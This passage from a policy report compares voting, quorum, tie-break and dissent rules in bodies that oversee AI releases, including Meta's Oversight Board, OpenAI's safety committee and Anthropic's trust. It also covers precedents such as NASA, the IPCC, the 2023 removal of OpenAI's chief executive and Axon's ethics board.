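NASA was open about the disagreement, publishing a joint statement by the two men two days after the review (NASA, 2006). They later explained their votes to reporters. Discovery launched on July 4, after weather delays, and landed safely on July 17. Scolese's dissent evidently did not end his career, since he became NASA's associate administrator the following year.

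The safe landing doesn't show who was right, because a flight with a 1 percent chance of disaster would still go well 99 percent of the time. If every flight carried that risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 16 percent over 17 flights and 63 percent over 100. An AI company should likewise be careful not to treat one harmless launch as proof that the dissenters were wrong.

The dissent forced Griffin to accept the risk personally and give his reasons in public, but it did not change his mind. He had made most of the decision before the review. The dissent also narrowed the dispute. O'Connor said that by the end of the meeting, people still disagreed about the danger to the shuttle, but everyone seemed to agree that the risk to the crew was acceptable. These risks could be separated because the crew could wait in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. An AI board can rarely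 make such a separation so easily, because the people whom a model might harm have no similar refuge.

Griffin was also responsible for the construction schedule that he cited as a reason to fly. A dissenter at an AI company faces the same difficulty if the safety dissent goes to a chief executive who has promised investors a launch date. The outside review panel that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would be less exposed to that pressure.

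NASA's rules forbid retribution against dissenters, but staff may not trust such a rule under every leadership. In July 2025, more than 280 current and former employees signed an open letter of "formal dissent" against changes the White House had imposed, and they described a culture of fear that silenced staff, FLYING reported. They did this even though the agency already had a procedure for internal dissent.

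### Consensus with recorded differences

Some expert bodies try to avoid dissent by discussing a text until everyone can accept it. One is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Scientists write its reports, and government delegates then go through each report's summary with them and approve it line by line.

Under the principles that the IPCC (1998) adopted and later amended, the panel must make its best efforts to reach consensus. If it can't agree on a report, it must explain the differing views and, on request, record them. Scientific differences go into the scientific document itself, and differences over policy or procedure go into the report of the meeting. The IPCC (2024) also requires a chapter's lead authors to record scientifically or technically valid views that they can't reconcile with the consensus.

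The rules allow governments and scientists to file formal minority reports on the summaries, the strongest form of this right, but they rarely do, according to De Pryck and Hulme (2022) in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*.

Critics say that seeking consensus softens the findings. The best-known dispute concerns the panel's 2007 projections of sea level rise. The climate scientist James Hansen argued that they were too low because the authors needed to agree and so discounted new, uncertain research on melting ice sheets. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that governments now needed a full account of the uncertainty more than they needed a consensus, because the unlikely outcomes could be the most damaging.

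The same thing could happen on an AI board. Suppose seven of nine members put the chance that a model causes serious harm at 1 percent, and two put it at 20 percent. All nine might sign a statement that the risk is "low but not negligible", although the average estimate is above 5 percent and two members think the danger is far greater. If the statement recorded the disagreement, readers would see both estimates.

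Governments can also remove points they dislike. When delegates approved the summary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report, Finland wanted it to say that fossil fuels were the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out (EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*). However, a study described in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* compared first drafts with approved summaries and found that the approved versions were often slightly longer but clearer, and generally not oversimplified. Chris Field, who co-wrote the study, had co-chaired an IPCC working group, so he wasn't a neutral observer. Both accounts could be accurate, since delegates can improve most of a text and still delete an important sentence.

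One reason to accept some softening is that the approval process gives governments a sense of ownership over the summaries, which makes it harder for them to dismiss the findings later, as De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval*. Another is that supporters of consensus fear opponents of climate policy would use any official dissent to discredit the whole report. De Pryck and Hulme are not persuaded, and point out that courts and parliaments keep their authority without unanimity. They suggest that voting and minority reports may be the only way for the panel to remain authoritative as it takes on more contested questions. Their argument seems even stronger for an AI board, which has to decide on a launch whether or not its members agree about the science.

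Consensus is also slow. By the Sunday evening of one approval session, delegates had been working for 72 hours straight, and the chair said the panel had never finished an approval on schedule (Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting*). The panel has had trouble agreeing even on its own timetable. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements* describes a meeting where the panel approved the outlines of its next reports but not the dates, although late reports could miss a planned review of progress under the Paris climate agreement.

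The IPCC's principles let it record differences once it judges that consensus is impossible, but they set no deadline for that judgment. An AI board that copies this system should add a deadline. For example, after two days of discussion, it could write any remaining differences into the decision and vote.

### Four ways to handle a dissent

An AI board could keep dissents in private minutes, send them to a higher body, or publish them with or without names. The table compares these designs on three problems. Retaliation here means any punishment for dissenting, such as losing a seat.

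| Design | Retaliation | Confidential safety information | Delay before a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private minutes | Executives can punish a dissenter without outsiders noticing | Stays inside the company | Almost none |
| Sent to a higher body | Managers know who dissented, but the higher body may be able to protect her | Can go in full to people with permission to see it | Depends on how quickly the higher body answers |
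| Published without names | Hides the dissenter from the public, but usually not from colleagues | Someone must remove dangerous or secret details | None if publication follows the launch |
| Published with names | Exposes the dissenter to everyone, but also makes punishment easier to notice | Someone must remove dangerous or secret details | None if publication follows the launch |

Private minutes suit members who need to describe a danger in detail. A dissent might explain how a model could help someone make a weapon, and publishing that could cause the harm the dissenter wants to prevent. But the executives who want to launch the model may also control who reads the minutes. In China, directors' dissents seem to have worked mainly by informing people outside the boardroom, which private minutes can't do.

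Sending the dissent to a higher body is the only one of these designs meant to change the decision before the launch. Its value depends on who receives the dissent and whether the launch waits for their answer. The appeal may be pointless if the model launches on schedule anyway. Making the launch wait could let a member cause delay by filing weak objections, though NASA's requirement for a sound rationale would limit this. A company could keep the delay short by having someone from the higher body attend the board's meeting, as Griffin did, or by requiring a written answer within a few days. If it sets such a deadline, the rules would have to state whether the launch still waits when no answer comes.

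Publishing a dissent without names, as Meta's Oversight Board does with its minority views, protects members from public abuse and from future employers who might hold a vote against them. It gives them much less protection from the company. If a committee votes three to one by show of hands, everyone in the room knows who objected, and executives can easily find out. A secret ballot would help, but a detailed written dissent may still reveal its author if only one member is an expert on the subject.

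Outsiders can still learn from votes published without names. In the interest-rate example, readers could calculate the average vote from the number of members who chose each rate. But they could not see which members' warnings later proved right or judge whether a dissenter had relevant expertise.

A signed dissent gives readers that information and lets the dissenter build a reputation for good judgment. If a company drops a member soon after she signs one, reporters can ask why. The Fed's experience suggests that newcomers would feel the most pressure from publicity, so signed dissents are riskier for a board with many new members. Even members appointed for a single term might worry about their later careers.

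A delay in publication can reduce the pressure, though the Fed's members changed their behavior even with a five-year lag. Five years would also be too long for outsiders to respond usefully to an objection about an AI model, because the company might have replaced the model several times by then. Publishing the objection on launch day would let customers and regulators consider it when deciding how to use or supervise the model.

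A board can combine these designs. Before a model's release, the dissenter could send a full account, including confidential test results, to a higher body, and the company could publish a shorter version with the model. The dissenter should approve the shorter version, since a company that edits it alone could remove an embarrassing argument by calling it a security risk. If the dissenter and the company can't agree on what to remove, an outsider with permission to read the full account could decide.

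## What the governing documents of AI oversight bodies say

Meta's Oversight Board publishes a nearly complete set of voting rules, but it reviews posts on Facebook and Instagram, not AI models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release, but the public agreements that describe this power contain no quorum or voting threshold. Before Anthropic's stock-market listing, its public charter showed how the directors broke ties, but the agreement governing the trustees who choose most of the directors was secret.

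### Meta's panels of five

Meta created the Oversight Board to rule on disputed content decisions, such as whether to take down a post. The Board's rulings on posts bind Meta unless carrying them out could break the law, but its policy recommendations are only advice. The main procedures are in the Board's charter (2023) and current bylaws (2025), and the charter prevails if the two conflict. The Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024) adds practical detail but isn't binding.

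A panel of five members decides each standard case, by consensus if possible and otherwise by majority vote. All five must take part and none may abstain, so a majority is always three votes and a tie is impossible. If a panelist can't attend, the board must reschedule the discussion or replace that panelist, so no one can block a decision by staying away.

If a fixed committee of five required everyone to attend, one illness would stop its work. Meta's board can require full attendance because its other members serve as substitutes. A small AI safety committee could do the same only if it named alternates in advance.

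Staff assign members to standard cases at random, subject to availability, and include at least one person from the region the post mainly affects. Random assignment prevents anyone from picking a friendly panel, but it sometimes gives a minority of the board a majority on a panel. If eight members of a 21-member board always voted together, they would hold at least three of the five seats on about 26 percent of panels (this calculation ignores the regional requirement).

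### What the full board can do

The full board provides a check on unrepresentative panels. Every member can read and comment on a draft decision before the board publishes it, and a majority can send the case to a new panel, which may reach the same decision as the first.

The charter requires a majority of the entire board, whereas the bylaws define a majority as more than half of the members present, with a quorum of more than half of all members. On a board of 21, the charter requires 11 votes, but six could be enough under the bylaws if only 11 members attended. Because the charter prevails, the higher number should apply. In the earlier example, 11 of the 13 members outside the faction would have to agree to send its decision back.

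For most other business, the full board decides by a majority of the members present. Each member has one vote, and nobody can vote by proxy. Members may abstain, but an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The chair has no extra vote, so a tied motion fails.

The board can also act without a meeting if every member entitled to vote has advance notice. This is much easier than on a Delaware company board, where every director must consent. However, the bylaws define a majority by the number of members "present", and it is unclear who counts as present when members vote by email. An AI board that copies this rule should specify what number the majority is based on for votes outside meetings.

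Under the rulebook, a single member can force a board meeting by telling a co-chair that a draft decision has serious implications that the whole board needs to discuss. The member's colleagues then have to hear the objection before the decision becomes final, though the member can't block it alone. This rule would suit an AI board that wants to protect dissent without giving each member a veto.

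### Deadlines and urgent cases

The committee that selects cases has up to 90 days to choose one, or longer in exceptional circumstances. The board then aims to decide within 90 days of announcing the selection. A standard case can therefore take about six months, which would be far too slow for a decision needed before a model launch.

An expedited case must end within 30 days. Meta can request one, and the board's co-chairs decide whether to accept. The co-chairs can also expedite a case themselves, but only with Meta's consent. Meta can make interim decisions about the post during the review. A harmful post that Meta has left online can therefore stay online until the review ends, much as a model would stay available while a board considered halting it.

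Urgent cases also lack two safeguards that standard cases have. The full board doesn't vote on the decision, and the co-chairs assign the panel, using one that is already sitting where possible. Three panelists can therefore decide the case alone. An AI board might accept that risk for a temporary halt, which it could later lift, but the risk would be harder to justify when approving a release that the company couldn't undo.

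The board's lead co-chair or a majority of its members can call a special meeting. Remote meetings normally require two days' notice, but the bylaws waive that minimum in an imminent emergency. Schuett and colleagues warned about boards that cannot call their own urgent meetings.

### How Meta's board prints minority views

The charter permits a divided panel to publish the reasons for its disagreement. The bylaws require this when the panel doesn't reach consensus, stating that the written decision "will also include any concurring or dissenting viewpoints". A concurring view supports the result for different reasons. The board doesn't publish the panelists' names.

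Members must keep their deliberations confidential and comment on decisions only through joint statements, which include all the views members expressed. A dissenter therefore can't explain in an interview what she thinks the majority got wrong, and depends on the published text for a fair account of her view.

The rulebook gives a dissenting panelist some protection, because the presiding panelist reports a draft as ready only once all five panelists have approved it. But this could also let a dissenter delay a decision by refusing to approve the wording, even though three votes are enough to decide the case. An AI board could avoid that problem by letting dissenters write their own section by a set deadline.

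Minority views have less protection in policy advisory opinions, which the board writes when Meta asks for advice on its rules, than in decisions on individual cases. The main drafter of an advisory opinion "will also aim to reflect any significant minority viewpoints". The drafter, who may belong to the majority, decides which views are significant. A safety board's advice to a company should follow the firmer rule for individual cases, because advice can influence many later launches.

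### Removing members and changing the rules

The board can request a member's removal by a two-thirds vote, excluding the member concerned from the vote, but only for breaking the code of conduct. The rules explicitly forbid removing members because of their decisions on content. This closely matches the advice from Schuett and colleagues to require both a special majority and a special reason for removal.

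The bylaws define which members are counted in the total for a majority vote, but not for a two-thirds vote. On a board of 21 voting on whether to remove one member, two thirds of the other 20 would be 14 votes. If the rule counted only those present and 11 of them attended, eight votes would be enough. A board that wants removal to be difficult should specify two thirds of all the other members.

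Members can also lose their seats without a two-thirds vote of the board. The board operates through a trust and a company that the trust owns. The company's individual managers can remove a member for misconduct if the trust's individual trustees consent, but the individual trustees are automatically the individual managers, so the same people hold both powers. Meta selects the trustees, although the charter requires them to be independent.

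Changing the board's voting rules takes the approval of two thirds of its members and the consent of the individual managers, so Meta can't do it alone. Meta must also consent to changes in how the board reviews cases, but neither Meta nor the managers may withhold consent unreasonably. These requirements protect the rules better than a bylaw that company directors can repeal by simple majority.

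### OpenAI's power to approve or halt

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight committee of the company's board. Its four members were the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chaired it, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. Along with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

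In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation under the control of its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object, on conditions that included keeping the committee in the nonprofit. Kolter told Fortune that the agreements largely confirmed the committee's existing powers.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit and the company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms the power to halt a release.

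If the committee can't agree, the model would be held under the approval right but could launch under the halt power. The memorandum doesn't settle which applies, because it leaves the approval right to the contract and doesn't specify which company actions count as relating to safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocates who monitor the restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed neither the contract's terms nor how it interprets that phrase.

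Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties on AI risk, the company won't deploy a model without further safeguards if it judges the remaining risk to be above an acceptable level. The committee's power to halt therefore matters most when the company considers the risk acceptable and the committee disagrees.

### The document that defines the committee's authority

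According to the memorandum, the committee's authority comes from a "Unanimous Written Consent" that the nonprofit's board signed on September 15, 2024. The title describes how the board adopted the document and doesn't mean that the committee must decide unanimously.

Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement sets a quorum, a voting threshold, a tie-breaking rule, a deadline or a rule for recording dissent. The consent or the nonprofit's bylaws might, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to publish the consent. If neither document does, Delaware's default rules would apply, so a majority of the committee's members would be a quorum and a majority of those present could decide.

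California's attorney general can see more than the public can, because OpenAI must give that office the contract containing the approval right and any important amendments to it. OpenAI must also give notice before making material changes to the committee's authority. But raising the number of votes needed for a halt might not count as a change to its authority, even though it could make the power much harder to use. A future agreement could remove the doubt by explicitly requiring notice of changes to the quorum and voting threshold.

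The committee has formally requested two delays, but because its voting rules are secret, outsiders can't tell whether those requests needed two votes, three or unanimity.

### What a tie would mean in a committee of four

The committee still had four members in November 2025. The table shows how it would have decided on a launch under Delaware's default rules, with no tie-break.

| How the four members divide | Vote to halt | Vote to approve |
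|---|---|---|
| 3 worried, 1 in favor of launch | Model waits | Model waits |
| 2 worried, 2 in favor | Model launches | Model waits |
| 2 worried, 1 in favor, 1 absent | Model waits | Model waits |
| 2 worried, 1 in favor, 1 present but abstaining | Model launches | Model waits |
| 1 worried, 2 in favor, 1 present but abstaining | Model launches | Model waits |
| 1 worried, 3 in favor | Model launches | Model launches |

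Two worried members win a halt vote if a colleague is absent, but they lose if she attends and abstains, because her presence raises the number of votes they need from two to three.

Giving Kolter a deciding vote would break ties, but it would also let him and one colleague decide either way when the other two disagreed. The committee could instead send ties to the nonprofit's full board, which shared oversight of launches under the 2024 arrangement. Not For Private Gain found that everyone on that board except Kolter was also a director of the company, so the decision would fall mostly to people who also run the business that wants to launch.

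### A fifth member

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation named only him and Kolter in its announcement. If the other three members from 2025 stayed, the committee now has five.

Adding a fifth member to a four-person committee makes motions to halt and motions to approve easier to pass, because a majority is three votes at either size when everyone attends. Two worried members of four can't halt a launch, but they can if a fifth member agrees with them. Two worried members of four can block an approval, but on a committee of five the other three could outvote them. The extra seat therefore favors caution only if its holder is cautious or the committee's main power is to halt.

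In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. If all five members attended, he would still need two other members to vote with him to halt a launch.

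The committee could still tie if one member were absent or recused herself. Christiano's announced recusal concerns his government job, so it shouldn't by itself keep him from voting on the committee.

Neither Christiano nor Kolter is a voting member of the company's board. If the membership is otherwise unchanged, the committee's other three members are directors of both the nonprofit and the company, and they could outvote these two. The agreements address this conflict by requiring directors to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity when they decide on safety and security, and to ignore stockholders' financial interests. This standard is clear, but outsiders can't check how members apply it without a record of their reasons.

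### Anthropic's board before the listing

Anthropic's main safeguard is that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, chooses most of the directors. Anthropic has no equivalent of the approval right in OpenAI's agreement.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the company's board as having seven seats on October 7, 2026. Common stockholders had elected chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, and preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust could elect the other four directors but had filled only three of those seats. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

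According to loops, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. With all seven seats filled, the four directors elected by the trust could outvote the other three. But a vacancy in one of the trust's seats would remove that majority, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could then decide a three-to-three split between the two groups. Directors don't have to vote in blocs, though, and those elected by the trust might disagree.

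The tie-break also replaces the usual default, under which a tied motion fails, so the chief executive could approve a launch after a tied vote. He could use it to pass a tied motion to halt a launch too, but he could usually delay a launch without the board.

Absences could give the chief executive even more influence. Under Delaware law, four of the seven directors are enough for a valid meeting unless the company's own rules set a different quorum. If only four attended and split two to two, the chief executive and one ally would win. A company that wants trust-elected directors to control safety decisions could require some of them to be present, as American research ethics committees do with nonscientists, or give one of them the tie-breaking vote.

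### The earlier 61 percent rule

Earlier versions of Anthropic's charter, as loops explains, required certain matters to be approved either by 61 percent of the directors or by the director elected by the preferred stockholders. A separate, confidential agreement listed those matters, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they related to safety.

On a full board of seven, 61 percent is 4.27, so such a motion would have needed five votes. The trust's four directors would have needed one more vote, from either the investors' director or another colleague.

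The version of the charter that loops described no longer contained this rule. Its removal doesn't prove that the trust's directors could act freely on the same matters, because a private agreement with investors may still give the investors' director special powers.

### How the trust makes decisions

Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as having five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors. When it later announced a new trustee, Anthropic added that the trustees choose new members in consultation with the company.

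The trust agreement was still unpublished when loops wrote, and so was a voting agreement that might limit whom the trust can appoint to the board. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how many trustees had to agree on a director. If a simple majority of five were enough, three trustees could choose most of the company's board and replace their two colleagues within a year as their terms ended. A threshold of four would prevent that, but it would let two trustees block an appointment and leave a board seat empty, and the trust could then lose its majority among the directors.

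The trust receives advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but it has no vote of its own on the transfer. If the trustees objected, they would have to persuade the directors or replace the ones they had elected, and the board would then have to act. This process could work in a dispute that lasts months, but it is slow if the trustees want to stop a launch planned for the following week.

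### When stockholders could overrule the trustees

Anthropic's founders and investors also kept a way to change the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to amend it. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent.

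The third route protected stockholders if the trustees behaved badly, but it also let stockholders weaken the trust for doing its job. The required supermajority was due to rise as Anthropic's technology became more powerful, so the override was easiest to use in the early years, when the trust had the least experience and reputation to defend itself.

Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts the supermajority threshold at 75 percent of voting power until November 2025. The wiki's automated check rates that figure only partly correct, because the calculation left out some classes of stock and 75 percent was one of two alternatives, the other involving majorities of the founders' and preferred stock. Both alternatives matter when judging the trust's independence, because a supermajority is a weaker safeguard if there is another way around it.

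By October 2026, according to loops, the charter gave other stockholders no way to override the trust. The trust's special stock could become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed and several classes of stockholders approved by supermajority. Loops presumed that the unpublished trust agreement contained the power to dissolve the trust over its objection.

### What the prospectus changes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on October 26 before its public stock sale, sets out a new division of votes in which the trust generally keeps the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. The prospectus bases that majority on authorized seats, so if a trust seat is empty, the trust's directors could lack a majority of those in office.

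The seven co-founders receive a special share through a company they own together. The share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose, so the founders can elect those directors even if every other stockholder objects. If the seven decide among themselves by simple majority, four of them would control that 50.1 percent.

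The contest for control of Anthropic's board is more between two small groups, the founders and the trust, than between the trust and public investors. The founders can't elect a majority of the directors while the trust keeps its seats, but they can win a vote with the support of only one or two of the trust's directors. Public investors could sell their stock in protest, but they couldn't replace the directors the founders choose.

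Under the old override, a 75 percent rule that counted the founders' votes in the same way would also have let them block any attempt to change the trust without its consent. They could have made such a change themselves with about half of the remaining votes.

Employees other than the co-founders receive a separate class of stock that lets them vote only on certain matters. Neither this stock nor the founders' special share carries any right to profits, which partly separates voting power from financial gain. But the founders and employees may also own ordinary stock, so they can still benefit when the company earns more.

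Anthropic's directors have a less specific safety duty than OpenAI's. They must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

### The written rules compared

The table uses Delaware's default rules for Anthropic's board where the company's charter gives no other rule. "Not stated" means that neither OpenAI's memorandum with California nor Delaware's announcement contains the rule, and "unpublished" means that Anthropic's trust agreement had not been published as of early October 2026.

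| | Meta: case panel | Meta: full board | OpenAI: safety committee | Anthropic: board before listing | Anthropic: trust before listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting threshold | Three of five | Simple majority for most business; two thirds to remove a member or change voting rules | Not stated | Simple majority | Unpublished |
| Base of the count | All five panelists | Members present; all members when sending back a case | Not stated | Directors present | Unpublished |
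| Quorum | All five | More than half of all members | Not stated | Four of seven | Unpublished |
| Tie-break | Not needed | None, so the motion fails | Not stated | Chief executive | Unpublished |
| Default outcome | Meta's decision on the post stands | The panel's decision stands | Model waits if it needs approval; launches if the committee must halt it | Management goes ahead unless it needs the board's approval | A board seat may stay empty |
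| Dissent | Published without names | Drafter aims to include significant minority views in policy opinions | Not stated | Delaware law lets directors record dissent from certain unlawful acts | Unpublished |
| Time limits | Target of 90 days after announcing a case; maximum of 30 days if expedited | Two days' notice for remote meetings, except in emergencies | Not stated | No general deadline for decisions | Unpublished |

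## What happened when AI boards split, delayed a launch or were passed over

In November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he had his job back five days later. Much about the vote is public because Elon Musk, a co-founder who later started a rival company, took OpenAI to trial in 2026, and lawyers questioned most of the people involved under oath.

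Their testimony needs some care because many of the witnesses had jobs, shares or reputations at stake. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes how the trial centered on whether either man could be trusted. The known cases are also unusual, since a board that quietly approves a safe model produces no lawsuit and few headlines, so they can't establish how often a voting rule works. They can still show how a board loses even when it follows its rules. Voting models and experiments tend to leave this out because every vote in them takes effect.

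### Four votes against a chief executive

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the business in 2023. Its members were Altman, company president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

The outside directors complained mainly that they could not rely on what the company told them. Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", the Piedmont Exedra reported from the courtroom. Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" (Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026)). He sent the evidence in a 52-page memo to only the three outside directors. He testified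 that Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear if he had learned of them.

Sutskever also said he had waited to act until a majority of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. That happened when several directors left in quick succession for unrelated reasons. With three more directors, the same four votes would have been one short of a majority. The vacancies let the chief executive's critics act, although the usual concern is that vacancies can disable a board.

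*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field) reports that on November 16, the four directors other than Altman and Brockman signed a document dismissing Altman and naming the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as his temporary replacement. They also removed Brockman from the board. Delaware's default rule requires written consent to be unanimous, so four signatures out of six would not have been enough without a meeting or a different rule in OpenAI's own documents. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in 2024 that the old board had acted within its broad discretion.

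The directors gave the public little explanation beyond saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Over the weekend, executives warned that the company would collapse without him. Microsoft, a major investor, offered to hire every employee, and more than 750 of them signed a letter threatening to leave. The board replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear, within two days. By Monday morning, Sutskever had signed the employees' letter himself. Altman returned five days after his removal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner and McCauley lost their seats (Fortune, 2026), while D'Angelo stayed on and later joined the Safety and Security Committee.

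### Would a different rule have changed the result?

A supermajority rule might not have stopped the vote, because on a board of six a two-thirds majority takes four votes, the same as a simple majority.

| Rule for removing the chief executive | Votes needed | Would four votes have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of all six directors | 4 | Yes |
| Two thirds of all six | 4 | Yes |
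| Three quarters of all six | 5 | No |
| Four fifths of the five directors other than Altman | 4 | Yes |
| Unanimity among those five | 5 | No |

With a threshold of five, Altman would have stayed in office unless he or Brockman voted for his removal, so the two executives could have blocked a decision about who ran the company. A board that wants a high threshold for such a decision should exclude the person concerned from the vote, as Meta's Oversight Board does when it votes on removing a member.

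The voting threshold doesn't explain the reversal either. The removals left four board members, and when Sutskever changed sides, the other three still had three quarters of the votes, enough to keep Altman out under almost any rule short of unanimity. They gave way because they could not run a company whose staff were about to leave.

Longer notice might have helped the directors prepare. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Much of his evidence came secondhand from Murati, and as far as he knew, no director spoke to the other witnesses the memo suggested. Asked why he hadn't done so himself, he said it hadn't occurred to him. With another two weeks, the directors could have checked the memo's claims and heard Altman's answers. They might also have found out that Murati wouldn't defend their decision. According to Field, Toner testified that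 Murati was waiting to see how things would turn out and didn't want the temporary post unless the board could "legitimize" the removal, not realizing that her own support would do that.

But notice would also have given Altman two weeks to rally support, which he managed to do in a weekend. McCauley heard reports that he and Brockman were phoning employees about "an evil coup". If they had started calling before the vote, Sutskever might have switched sides earlier and left the board split three to three, with Altman still in charge. The board could have gained time more safely by putting Altman on short leave while an outside investigator checked the evidence, though this would also have required a vote that the staff would accept.

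A published statement of reasons seems more promising. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and a vague accusation from directors many of them didn't know. Sutskever had not expected them to feel strongly either way, so the board apparently didn't realize how much it needed to explain. Writing for publication would also have forced the directors to separate what they could prove from what Murati had told them. But accusations of dishonesty could have brought a lawsuit, and a weak example would have discredited the strong ones. Microsoft's offer of jobs would also still have stood, and it let employees side with Altman at little risk.

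One reading of these events is that a small faction acted too fast. Four people, none of them in charge of the business, upended a large company on evidence they hadn't checked. WilmerHale criticized the board for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The four also hadn't decided what to do next. Sutskever recalled that on the Saturday the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, which he was very unhappy about but the others were much more willing to consider. A higher threshold or a required waiting period would have been a reasonable protection against such a decision.

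The other reading is that a lawful majority lacked the power to make its decision hold. Two thirds of the directors had agreed, one of them after considering the step for at least a year, and they used the strongest power a board has over a chief executive. But an investor could hire the whole staff. Toner later said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with what she regarded as an intimidation tactic (Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). On this view, a higher voting threshold would only have weakened the board further.

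Evidence supports both readings, and they are compatible. The board lost support by acting hastily, and it needed so much support because its votes alone couldn't control the company. For a safety board, this lack of control is harder to fix than haste. Halting a launch requires less of a company than replacing its leader, since employees only have to wait. But if executives ignore the halt, the directors' last resort is to dismiss them, and the 2023 vote showed that a dismissal can be reversed.

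### Axon's eight-to-four vote

Unlike OpenAI's directors, who had legal authority, the ethics board at Axon, the maker of Tasers and police body cameras, could only give advice. In the spring of 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers.

The members knew the company didn't have to follow that advice, so they had also discussed what safeguards a trial would need if Axon went ahead. On June 2, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. This was much broader than the police trial the board had voted on. Nine members resigned, saying in a joint statement that before the announcement they had urged Axon to pull back. By the time their resignations became public on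 June 6, Axon had paused the project.

Eight of the twelve votes cast is exactly two thirds, so the board would have reached the same recommendation under a simple majority or a two-thirds rule. Neither rule would have made the recommendation binding. The decision was the company's, and it could have made the announcement even after a unanimous vote.

Eight members voted against the police trial and nine resigned, so at least one of those who resigned had not voted against it. That person may have accepted a narrow experiment under strict controls but objected to the plan for schools, or to the way the company treated its advisers. A company that looks only at the result of a vote could miss how much of its support depends on conditions.

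The threat of resignation seems to have affected Axon more than the vote did, because the pause came within days of the public dispute and not after the recommendation. But the effect of the members' protest is hard to separate from that of the wider criticism of arming drones in schools. Resignation is also a poor substitute for a binding halt, because members can use it only once. Those who leave can't review the next product, and those who stay may be the ones who agree with the company. Google's 2019 external advisory council had less chance to influence the company, because Google dissolved it about a week after announcing it.

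### Releases that never reached the board

A board with the power to stop a launch can still fail to do so if nobody consults it. OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review models before release. At the 2026 trial, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified about a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had released in India through Bing before the board reviewed it.

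The model formally needed the board's approval, but the release went ahead without a vote, so a higher voting threshold or a larger quorum would not have helped.

According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell argued that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", though she didn't claim that the model was very dangerous. Skipping a review matters even if the model turns out to be safe, because the review is meant to find out whether it is. A company that learns it can skip the step for a minor release may also do so again when it has more to lose from a delay.

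A second dispute concerned a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, testified that a board should not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he answered on the assumption that the lawyers' account was true. Sutskever had included the episode in his memo, but when lawyers asked him whether the model had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, he said he didn't know. He had heard the story from Murati and had not asked the company lawyer whose opinion was at issue.

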